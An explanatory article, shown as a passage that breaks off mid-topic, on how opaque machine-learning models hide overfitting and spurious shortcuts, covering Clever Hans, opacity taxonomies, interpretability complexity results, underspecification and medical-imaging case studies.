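# Rule transparency in machine learning: why errors are harder to find when a model's rule is unknown

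## What do "rule", "overfitting" and "spurious pattern" mean?

Machine learning makes software from examples. A programmer using older methods automates lending decisions by writing out the conditions for approval. With machine learning, the programmer gathers past applications, records whether each borrower repaid, and runs a procedure that searches for a formula to reproduce those outcomes. The resulting formula is the model, a function f that takes an input x (an application) and returns an output f(x) (an estimated chance of repayment).

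The staff who use such a model often see only its outputs. They can enter an application and read the estimate without being able to say what in the application produced it. People who have to rely on the model have a practical reason to ask whether mistakes are harder to find in its formula than in one they can read. Asking this precisely requires a few terms.

### Written rules and fitted rules

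A trained model's inference rule, or rule for short, is the mapping it applies, including which features of the input it uses and how it combines them. Every model has a rule, even if nobody has written it down. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) write that any neural network (a model built from layers of simple adjustable calculations) implements a decision rule that relates input to output.

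By contrast, an official's rule, such as "refuse the loan if monthly debts exceed 40 percent of income", states its feature and threshold, so people can argue about both before anyone applies. European law makes a similar distinction. *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage of the European Union's AI Act, excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons" from the definition of an AI system. It treats the capability to infer, which includes deriving models from data, as a key characteristic of such systems.

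Fitting replaces the argument with a search. The developer picks a general form for the function, with adjustable numbers in it (the parameters, θ), and a measure L of how wrong an output is. The training procedure then looks for the values of θ that make the average error over the n examples as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the recorded answer for example i. The expression has no term for why a feature predicts the answer, so any feature that lowers the average error gets weight in the rule.

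The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* compares the two approaches in college admissions. Traditionally, admissions officers debate how to weigh achievements, character and special circumstances. A college that fits a model chooses a target, such as the grades an applicant would earn, and leaves the weighting to the data, so the debate is largely about the target. Unberath, a specialist in AI-assisted medicine, goes further, saying in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* that "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction". "Zero" is a little strong, because developers rule out some formulas when they choose the inputs and the form of the function, but within those limits the data determine the formula.

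### Overfitting and spurious patterns

Training data are the examples that the procedure fits, say 8,000 past loans. A held-out test measures accuracy on data that come from the same source but that the developer kept out of training, say 2,000 other loans picked at random from the same files. The AI Act's legal definitions are similar. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market. The Act also defines validation data, which developers use to tune the training process and, among other things, to prevent overfitting.

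Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample, so that accuracy falls on new data from the same source. Suppose four of the 8,000 borrowers in the training data have surnames beginning with X, and all four defaulted. A flexible enough function can reduce training error by rating borrowers with those surnames as riskier, but this doesn't help predict the other 2,000 loans. If the model is right on 99 percent of the training loans and 78 percent of the held-out ones, the 21-point gap is a sign of overfitting.

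A spurious pattern, or shortcut, is a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but has no meaningful connection to the answer, so it fails when conditions change. For example, photographs of cows usually show grass, so a model can label cows by detecting grass. Because this pattern appears in the held-out photographs as well as the training sample, accuracy stays high until the model is given a photograph of a cow on a beach. This is an example of a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use.

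Geirhos and colleagues built a small demonstration that shows the difference between these ideas. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance because its rule used location. The network could have learned several other rules, and the table shows how each would perform. The memorising rule and the separate columns for position and size are additions to the original example.

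| Rule | Training data | Held-out test | Positions changed | Sizes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
| Count white pixels (the moons are smaller) | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

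The second row shows overfitting in the strict sense, which appears as a gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy. A model that relies on a spurious pattern may show no such gap, because the test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). The last two columns show that a changed test reveals a shortcut only if the change disturbs it, so moving the shapes around would not expose a pixel-counting rule.

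Not everyone distinguishes these terms. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) describes a chest X-ray model that relies on hospital markings as one that "overfits to source institution features". In the strict vocabulary, that model relies on a shortcut. The paper also defines a generalisation gap as test error minus training error, using test data from a shifted distribution. A developer who looked for that gap with an ordinary held-out test, where the data comes from the same distribution as the training data, might well find nothing.

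Whether a pattern is "spurious" depends on the task, so no statistic can determine it. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between the answer and an input feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, however strong the correlation is. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so the background is informative, but it is still spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious. Other spurious patterns come from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird pictures carry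 a photographer's signature.

In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead call these correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. The two accounts usually pick out the same features, but not always. For example, a background that goes with the bird in every photograph a model will ever be given is irrelevant to the intended task but never causes an error. Someone who cares only about accuracy in that setting could reasonably let the model use it, though it is hard to know that the setting will last.

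The star-and-moon network dates from 2020 and is outdated as a guide to what current systems can do, but the failure it illustrates still occurs. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reported on a Case Western Reserve study of two neural networks trained on 250 experimental X-ray diffraction patterns, the traces that X-rays leave after scattering from a material. Only one network used the relevant physical signals, while the other reached high accuracy by using noise.

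### Clever Hans

Researchers often call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin. Thousands of people watched Hans, and horse trainers looked for signals for many months and found none. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. In September 1904, a group of thirteen people, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no tricks.

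The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive experiments that autumn, changing one condition at a time, and published them in 1907 (English edition *Clever Hans*, Pfungst, 1911). When he showed Hans cards with numerals on them, Hans tapped the correct number in 98 percent of the 42 trials where the questioner knew it and in 8 percent of the 49 where nobody present did. To test addition, two men each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, against 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. Pfungst then used large blinders to find the source of the help. Hans answered correctly in 89 percent of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 percent of those in which he certainly could not.

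Hans was responding to movements that the questioners did not know they were making. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads jerked up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by producing wrong answers on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such trials gave similar results.

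Hans had answered correctly, but not by the method people supposed. More of the usual performances, which were in effect a held-out test, would not have revealed this, because the questioner always knew the answer and stood in view. Pfungst exposed the horse's rule by deliberately arranging a distribution shift, and he had to arrange it carefully. With smaller blinders, the experimenters could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered over the edge, and 72 percent of his answers in those trials were correct. Anyone who counted those doubtful trials as ones in which Hans could not see the questioner, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual cue.

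### Faults in the rule and faults in the case

Hans gave correct answers using a bad rule, and a good rule can give a wrong answer, so it helps to name the two problems separately. A rule-level error is a fault in the rule itself, which affects every case of a certain kind. A case-level error is a wrong output in one case, whatever the quality of the rule.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives examples of rule-level and case-level errors. A coach who picks a track team by sneaker colour makes a rule-level error, however consistently the coach applies the criterion, because sneaker colour doesn't help the team win. A mistake in a loan applicant's credit file may cause a case-level error, even if the lender's rule is excellent. Case-level errors also arise with accurate inputs, since a rule that is right 95 percent of the time is still wrong for one person in twenty. For example,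 an insurer that charges more for red sports cars because it has seen many accidents in them will overcharge the occasional highly skilled driver who owns one.

The two can be hard to distinguish when only one output is available. The same chapter describes an automated assessment of how much home care people should receive. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. On its own, this looks like a mistake in one file. But the form could lead assessors to make the same entry for other amputees, in which case the fault lies in what the system takes into account.

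Someone who knows the applicant can often spot a case-level error and fix it by correcting the file or overriding the output. A rule-level error will recur in similar cases despite such corrections, until someone changes the model or stops using it. A model with a rule-level error can also produce a long run of correct outputs, as happened with the model that relied on grass to identify cows.

### Who has to decide

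A decision-maker is a person or body that acts on a model's output or decides whether to deploy the model.

A hospital, lender or agency decides whether to deploy a model. The AI Act calls such a body a "deployer", and calls the body that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name a "provider". Rule-level errors matter most to deployers because their decision covers all future cases. A clinician, judge or loan officer decides whether to follow one output about one person. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets the human overseer disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. That power is of little use to an overseer who can't tell which outputs call for it. Regulators and the outside bodies that assess products for them decide whether to permit a use or let it continue,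 usually without meeting the people it affects.

These decision-makers differ in how much they can know about the rule. A model has rule transparency for a person who can say which features drive its outputs, and how, well enough to predict its behaviour on new cases. It is opaque to anyone who cannot, whether because of secrecy, lack of training or the model's complexity.

The disputed claim is that opacity makes overfitting, spurious patterns and other errors harder for decision-makers to notice. The claim is about detecting errors, so it could be true even if opaque models made no more errors than readable ones.

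## When does someone know a model's rule?

Whether someone knows a model's rule depends on who they are and what they need to do with it. Philosophers of science studied this problem in computer simulations before most of the current debate about machine learning, and their definition is a good starting point.

### Known by whom, and for what

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys considers most computer simulations essentially opaque, because no person or group could examine and justify every step of the computation.

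Because the definition mentions a person and a time, a model can be opaque to a loan officer but not to an engineer, and it can stop being opaque to the engineer after some analysis. Opacity also depends on which elements are relevant. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that people with different interests look for different elements and often have no common standard for which ones count. Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, give two examples. Researchers who model human vision may find a neural network more transparent than a set of explicit rules, because the network shows how something that works a little like a brain could do the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a network, since neither describes the biological mechanism.

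Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022) observe in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* that the definition leaves the word "know" unexplained. They ask instead whether the person has a justification for the algorithm's input, procedure and output, and they count the algorithm as opaque if any of these justifications is missing. This test excludes lucky guesses. An officer who guesses correctly that a model refuses people with high debts will predict many of its decisions, but can't defend the guess when a colleague disputes it.

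The word "all" is also too strict for most purposes, since it groups a person who misses one minor element with a person who knows nothing. Greif cites Beisbart, another philosopher, who treats opacity as a matter of degree. On his account, a process is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This graded version seems more useful for finding errors, because someone who knows only that a model gives extra credit for missed payments already knows enough to object.

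### Secrecy, training and scale

Burrell's widely used 2016 taxonomy traces opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the scale at which algorithms operate. Each calls for a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy, but a regulator who receives source code may still need to hire a programmer or train staff to read it. If the model is too large for even a skilled reader with full access to follow, someone has to build a simpler model or find a way to describe the complex one.

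Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, extend Burrell's taxonomy and argue that secrecy and the need for expertise have little to do with machine learning in particular. A bank could keep its criteria secret even when clerks applied them by hand. In their view, machine learning adds inscrutability (rules too complex, numerous and interdependent for a person to understand) and a separate problem, nonintuitive rules, discussed at the end of this section.

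De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, argues that anyone calling for transparency also has to specify what the organisation should disclose and to whom. The organisation might disclose how it collects data, builds the model or uses it, and it might disclose this to an oversight body, the people affected or everyone. De Laat favours full transparency for oversight bodies alone, partly because publication could leak private data or help people game the model. Under that arrangement, a lender's rule could be transparent to the regulator but not to any applicant.

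### The algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and technical illiteracy and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that skilled users can lack. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level logic that turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data.

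A person can have any of these without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same model with two standard software packages. They knew what both packages were supposed to compute, but comparing the results exposed coding errors cosmologists had not known about. Run transparency covers faults outside the code. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, which reading the program will not reveal.

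Functional transparency is closest to knowing the rule, but a machine learning system has two algorithms, the procedure that fits the model and the fitted model itself. Textbooks explain the fitting procedures, so a vendor can truthfully say that its algorithm is well understood even when nobody understands the fitted model's rule.

Creel also discusses two tests from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A model is *simulatable* if a person, given the input and the parameters, can work through every calculation needed for the output in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Creel objects to simulatability because a person can work through one case without understanding the model. A program might have one very short path, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and thousands of others that nobody can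 follow.

Selbst and Barocas treat simulation as a minimum requirement for understanding, but they allow it to be partial. A person might know how a change in income affects the output without being able to predict every output. This is a lower standard than full rule transparency, but it could be enough to catch an error involving income.

### Why size is enough

Some philosophers distinguish inference-opacity from training-opacity. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why it gives the outputs it does. It is training-opaque if they cannot explain how the training data led to its parameters. Inference-opacity is the bigger obstacle to finding an error in the model's rule, while training-opacity makes it harder to work out where the error came from.

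Modern neural networks are large, nonlinear and use continuous values, and people have blamed each of these properties for inference-opacity. Studying networks alone can't show which one is responsible, because they usually have all three. One test is to start with a model that anyone can read, such as a small decision tree, add one of these properties, and check whether people can still read it.

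If the added property is size, a tree with five questions might become a tree with a million. Each question is as plain as before, but nobody can keep enough of them in mind to say what the tree does in general, and often no shorter equivalent exists. The same problem can arise in a model that rates film reviews by adding up a score for each word. For a short review, "eight favourable words outweighed four unfavourable ones" is a reasonable explanation. But if the review is as long as a book and thousands of words each contribute a little, no list that a person could take in would explain the result. Size is therefore enough for inference-opacity.

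Someone can know a model's rule even if it uses continuous values or is nonlinear. A points score that multiplies a debt ratio by 0.7 and adds 1.2 for each missed payment is easy to read. A function is linear if a given change in an input always has the same effect on the output. Income tax with several bands is nonlinear, but people can still follow it. The rule "lend small sums to new customers and large sums to existing ones" is also nonlinear, because the effect of the loan's size reverses between the two groups, but it takes only one sentence to state.

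Selbst and Barocas list nonlinearity among the properties that make models harder to understand, along with sudden jumps, effects that change direction and a large number of variables. Nonlinearity can make each step harder to follow without being enough, by itself, to make a small model opaque.

However, a model's size probably makes errors hardest to find when its features interact. Nobody can grasp the whole of a points score with 10,000 lines, but a reader can still look up the line for missed payments and see whether it adds or subtracts points. In a tree or network of similar size, the effect of missed payments may depend on many other features, so there is no single line to look up.

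Training-opacity, by contrast, arises because networks usually learn from small batches of data in a random order, and the final parameters can depend on that order. Size alone does not cause this problem, since anyone with the data could recount every entry in a huge table of word frequencies. The training history also does not explain why the finished model is hard to read, because exactly the same parameters would be just as hard to read if someone had drawn them at random.

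The philosopher Florian Boge, as summarised by Greif, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. How-opacity (h-opacity) concerns how the model operates, including how it changes in response to data, and what-opacity (w-opacity) concerns what it has learned. A researcher could have recorded every update to the star-and-moon network described earlier and still not have known that it had learned to use location. Boge regards what-opacity as special to machine learning, where nobody chooses the learned features in advance. The test above gives some reason to doubt this. A hidden unit that combines two inputs is no stranger than momentum, which combines mass and velocity. The difficulty starts when the combinations become long. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, a 2026 conference paper, Gim argues that many explanation methods make the computation more visible but leave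 what the model learned largely unresolved.

### One loan rule in three forms

Suppose a lender approves applicants whose monthly debts are at most 40 percent of their income, who have missed no payments in the past year, and who applied using a web browser that did not come with their device. The application form has twelve other yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant owns a car, but the answers do not affect the decision.

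If the lender prints these three conditions, a loan officer, engineer or regulator who reads them can predict every decision and tell refused applicants what would have to change. A model whose rule a person can read directly is called a glass-box model.

Suppose the lender's software stores the same rule as a decision tree that asks the twelve irrelevant questions first. The tree contains 2¹² = 4,096 copies of the three questions that matter, one for each combination of earlier answers, and has 16,384 end points. The officer can still follow one application to its end in at most 15 steps. But the path includes questions about car ownership as well as debts, so the officer could easily tell an applicant, wrongly, that owning a car made a difference. To find out that it never does, someone has to compare the copies across the whole tree. The officer can't realistically do this by hand, but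 the engineer can write a short program to do it.

Finally, suppose the engineer trains a neural network to give the same outputs. The network has 15 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each and one output, with 11,801 parameters in total. The officer sees only "approve" or "refuse". The engineer has white-box access, meaning the ability to inspect the parameters and internal activity, and can calculate the output for any application.

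Someone can have a network's weights (the parameters on its connections) without knowing its rule. As Creel explains, they can trace every unit's response to a new input through to the output, yet be unable to say why the network produced that output or how much each unit contributed. Humphreys quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and the problem would be how to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Two files of weights can also look quite different and contain the same rule, because reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, does not change any output. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

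In this small case, the engineer can find the rule by testing every possible application. Fifteen yes-or-no answers allow 32,768 applications, which a computer can run through the network in moments. The engineer would see from the results that approval depends on exactly three answers. The network's rule would then be transparent to the engineer, although the individual weights would be no easier to interpret. With 100 yes-or-no questions, there would be about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible applications, too many to run.

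What the regulator knows depends on what the lender provides. If the lender provides only accuracy figures, even the three-condition version is opaque to the regulator. If it provides the 11,801 parameters, the regulator also needs an engineer. If it provides the engineer's summary, the regulator can predict the decisions but must trust the engineer. The regulator also needs the 32,768 results, or another way to check the summary, to have the kind of justification that Kubyshkina and Petrolo require.

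### How hard the questions are for a computer

Some kinds of model allow much faster methods than running every possible input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) compares how hard it is to answer the same questions about perceptrons, multilayer networks and free binary decision diagrams. A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold. A multilayer network is a neural network with hidden layers, like the one above. A free binary decision diagram, as *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) defines it, is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which no path asks the same question twice. A decision tree is a special case of this diagram in which branches never rejoin.

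The comparison covers three queries, given here in terms of the loan example:

- **Minimum change required:** how few answers would have to change to reverse the decision? For an applicant who fails only the browser condition, it is one.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of the applicant's answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the other answers are? For a refusal, it is one failed condition. For an approval, it is all three conditions.
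- **Count completions:** if some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? If all three conditions hold, all 4,096 do. If any one of them fails, none do.

Four of these counts would prove the whole loan rule: one with all three conditions met, and three with a different condition failed each time. The table compares the models on each query, under standard complexity-theory assumptions.

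| Query | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | easy | easy | harder |
| Minimum sufficient reason | harder than for a perceptron | easiest | hardest |
| Count completions | easiest | as hard as for a multilayer network | as hard as for a perceptron |

"Easy" means computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Multilayer networks are never the easiest models to answer questions about, which supports the common view that they are more opaque. But counting completions is no easier for a perceptron, a standard example of a transparent model, than for a multilayer network, so which model is easier to know depends partly on the question.

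These are theorems, so they do not go out of date as tests of particular AI systems do. However, they describe worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse. They also measure a computer's work relative to the size of the model, so a diagram with a million questions can count as easy even though no person could read it. A diagram may also need to be far larger than a network to express the same rule.

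*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to how much of an input could change without altering the output. For example, an applicant who fails all three loan conditions could change 14 of the 15 answers and still be refused. This query is also easier to answer for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations restricted to realistic inputs, which rules out telling a 20-year-old applicant to get 30 years of work experience. If a neural network is used to determine which inputs are realistic, the difficulty of analysing that network dominates for a broad family of queries, even when the model being explained is simple, so a readable model can lose its advantage.

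In large language models, researchers look for circuits, which are structures of connected components that help show how the network processes information. The computation needed to find them can grow quickly. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) requires computation proportional to L(L − 1)/2, where L is the number of places in the model that the researcher wants to connect, so doubling L roughly quadruples the computation.

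### Readable but nonintuitive

The officer, the engineer and the regulator can all understand and apply the browser condition in the loan rule, but none of them can tell from the rule whether the condition is a spurious pattern. Selbst and Barocas call a relationship like this nonintuitive, meaning that people can see what it is but cannot sensibly explain why it holds.

The condition is based on a real finding, discussed by Selbst and Barocas, that employees who had installed a browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An analytics officer at the company involved suggested that installing a browser is a sign of an informed consumer. The rule looks the same whether that explanation is right, some other trait accounts for both behaviors, or the pattern is a coincidence.

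An old credit-scoring system is also readable line by line. It gave applicants 39 points for less than 6 months at their address, 30 points for 6 months to 1 year 5 months, and 27 points for 1 year 6 months to 3 years 5 months. Applicants got 39 points again only after seven and a half years. A clerk could apply this table easily, but it doesn't show whether recent movers really repaid more often or whether the developers had fitted a chance pattern in their sample.

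Intuition works well on obvious cases, such as a rule that rewards missed payments. It helps less with a rule that is merely strange. Selbst and Barocas imagine a model of pneumonia risk that depends on whether the patient has skin cancer. A doctor would have no good explanation for this, but it would be wrong to dismiss the rule for that reason alone. People can also find explanations too easily. Selbst and Barocas recalled a well-known model that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies, but they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they checked the source. They suggest that the explanation would have been equally convincing with the animals swapped.

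People can keep a model's strange relationships unless they are clearly wrong, or discard them unless someone can justify them. Selbst and Barocas think both approaches rely too heavily on intuition. They recommend examining how the model was developed, including which alternatives the developers considered and what constraints they worked under. For the loan rule, a regulator could use those records to check whether the lender had ever tried the browser condition on applicants from a different year or region, which the three printed conditions don't show, however clear they are.

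## Why can a high test score hide a bad rule?

A rule can be bad even if it improves a model's score on a large, fair test. A lender that had to defend the browser condition would probably start by comparing test scores, to show that a model with the condition predicts repayment better on held-out loans than a model without it. An invented example from medicine shows how this defence can fail.

### A text tag that outscores a medical sign

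Suppose a hospital has 1,000 held-out chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a certain disease. A true sign of the disease, such as a shadow on the lung, appears in 80 percent of the sick patients and is absent in 80 percent of the healthy ones. Some images carry a text tag, because the ward that treats most of the sick patients prints one on its films. The tag's presence or absence matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of the images. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tag is equally common in those with and without the sign.

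Rule A answers "disease" when the sign is present, and rule B answers "disease" when the tag is present. Multiplying the percentages gives the number of images of each kind:

| | Tag agrees with diagnosis | Tag disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agrees with diagnosis | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Sign disagrees | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Rule A scores 80 percent because it is right on the images in the top row, while Rule B scores 95 percent because it is right on those in the left-hand column. The training images came from the same hospital and have the same percentages, so B also scores about 95 percent on them, leaving no gap between its training and test scores.

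Giving the training procedure both features doesn't help. When the sign and the tag conflict, the tag is right in 190 of 230 cases, so a procedure that minimises error will learn to follow the tag every time, which is rule B again. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure, meaning that the most accurate rule for the available data has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink contained real information about the diagnosis, but it would be missing if the network examined the patient before the doctor did.

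Suppose a second hospital prints the tag on half its films, whatever the patient's condition. Rule B's accuracy falls to 50 percent, while rule A's stays at 80 percent because the sign still has the same relationship to the disease. A buyer who chose the model with the higher held-out score would have the one that is 30 points less accurate at this hospital.

Real models have failed this way. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) describes text labels on medical images as a typical shortcut. A model that relies on them gets high test results on images with the labels and fails badly on images without them. Geirhos and colleagues describe an older pneumonia model that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because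 pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others, the model could predict it fairly well from the hospital without learning much about the disease.

### Finding the tag by splitting the test set

Rule B's weakness is already visible in the first hospital's test data, if someone looks at the 50 images where the tag and the diagnosis disagree. B gets none of them right, and A gets 40 right, its usual 80 percent.

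To find the fault, though, the auditor has to split the images by both tag and health, and look at the 25 sick patients without a tag and the 25 healthy patients with one. Comparing tagged images with untagged ones doesn't reveal the fault, because B is right on 475 of 500 in each group. Comparing sick patients with healthy ones gives the same two figures.

These groups can also be too small to be informative. A test of 100 images would contain about five where the tag and the diagnosis disagree. Delzer and Bender compared methods for correcting shortcuts and found that validation data contained too few such cases to choose between models or tune them reliably.

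Splitting the test images by attribute can reliably expose a shortcut, such as the tag, only if the auditor thinks of it and someone records which images have it. If the auditor lists 40 yes-or-no attributes that might matter, such as the scanner's make or the patient's position, there are 40 single splits to check. A shortcut may also depend on two attributes together, as when the tag is informative on films from one scanner but not another, and 40 attributes make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a faultless model would produce about 39 false alarms across those pairs.

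Someone who knows that rule B uses the tag doesn't need any of these splits. The same error takes much more work to find when the rule is unknown.

### Rules that get the same score

A held-out test estimates a rule's accuracy on one distribution, P, which is the probability that the rule gives the right answer for a case from that source. For any two rules f and g, the difference in accuracy can't be larger than the share of cases on which their outputs differ:

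|acc_P(f) − acc_P(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If the sign and the tag always appeared together at the first hospital, rules A and B would give the same output for every image there, and the right-hand side would be zero. No number of test images from that hospital could distinguish the rules, even though they would behave very differently at the second.

D'Amour and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in machine learning, underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Which one it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

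One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so one can estimate only that difference from early data. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5 percent in the second.

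Underspecification can occur even in a model like this one, whose equations anyone can read. Being able to read the equations gives people a way to choose between the candidates. An epidemiologist who sees D = 10 can compare it with evidence on how long patients stay infectious, and D'Amour and colleagues note that modellers use outside data of this kind.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a neural network image classifier that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost equal, averaging 75.9 percent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on the altered ones.

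The seed can also determine how much a model relies on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to score how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each version rated a sentence about a nurse, for example, as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". On the main task, the versions' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who saw only the main score would have had little reason to prefer one version to another.

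The effect persists in the much more capable systems that have replaced those models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times from the same released model, using 460 hours of audiobook recordings and changing only the random seed. On held-out audiobooks, the six runs' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the run with the best audiobook score had the worst score. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech reduced the seed's effect on differences between demographic groups but did not remove it. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one model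 better than another.

### Do better scores usually carry over?

Researchers who compared many models have often found that models with higher held-out accuracy also do better on data from new sources. They call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and many have taken it as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If so, picking the model with the best score would be a reasonable choice for a buyer.

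Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested 1,800 models that decide whether a chest X-ray shows anything abnormal. The models learned from four collections of X-rays, and the researchers tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the original collections had a strong positive correlation (0.86) with accuracy on the new one. The researchers then searched the new collection for images where this relationship reversed, and found 55,000 out of 71,433 on which the correlation was −0.60. On those images, models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse.

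A search for a negative correlation might find one by luck, so the researchers measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive for randomly chosen images and was only weakly positive for the images that models most often got wrong, so neither small samples nor difficult images explain the reversal. The group of images with a negative correlation was much smaller in some other datasets, and contained only 250 of 3,929 images in one collection of drawings and photographs.

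Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 percent of new data. The correlations support a weaker claim, because a model can do slightly worse than its rivals on these images and still do well. They show that a good average at a new hospital can hide a large group of patients for whom the models with higher original scores did worse. Finding that group required labelled images from the new hospital, which a buyer may not have before deployment.

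### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

In a 2024 study in *Scientific Reports*, Hill, Koback and Schilling deliberately gave a model an impossible task. They trained ResNet18, a small image network, to tell from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and numbered more than 25,000 according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

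Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the trait above a randomly chosen person who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Some press reports, including one by ZME Science, present these figures as accuracies of 63 and 73 percent, but accuracy is a different measure.

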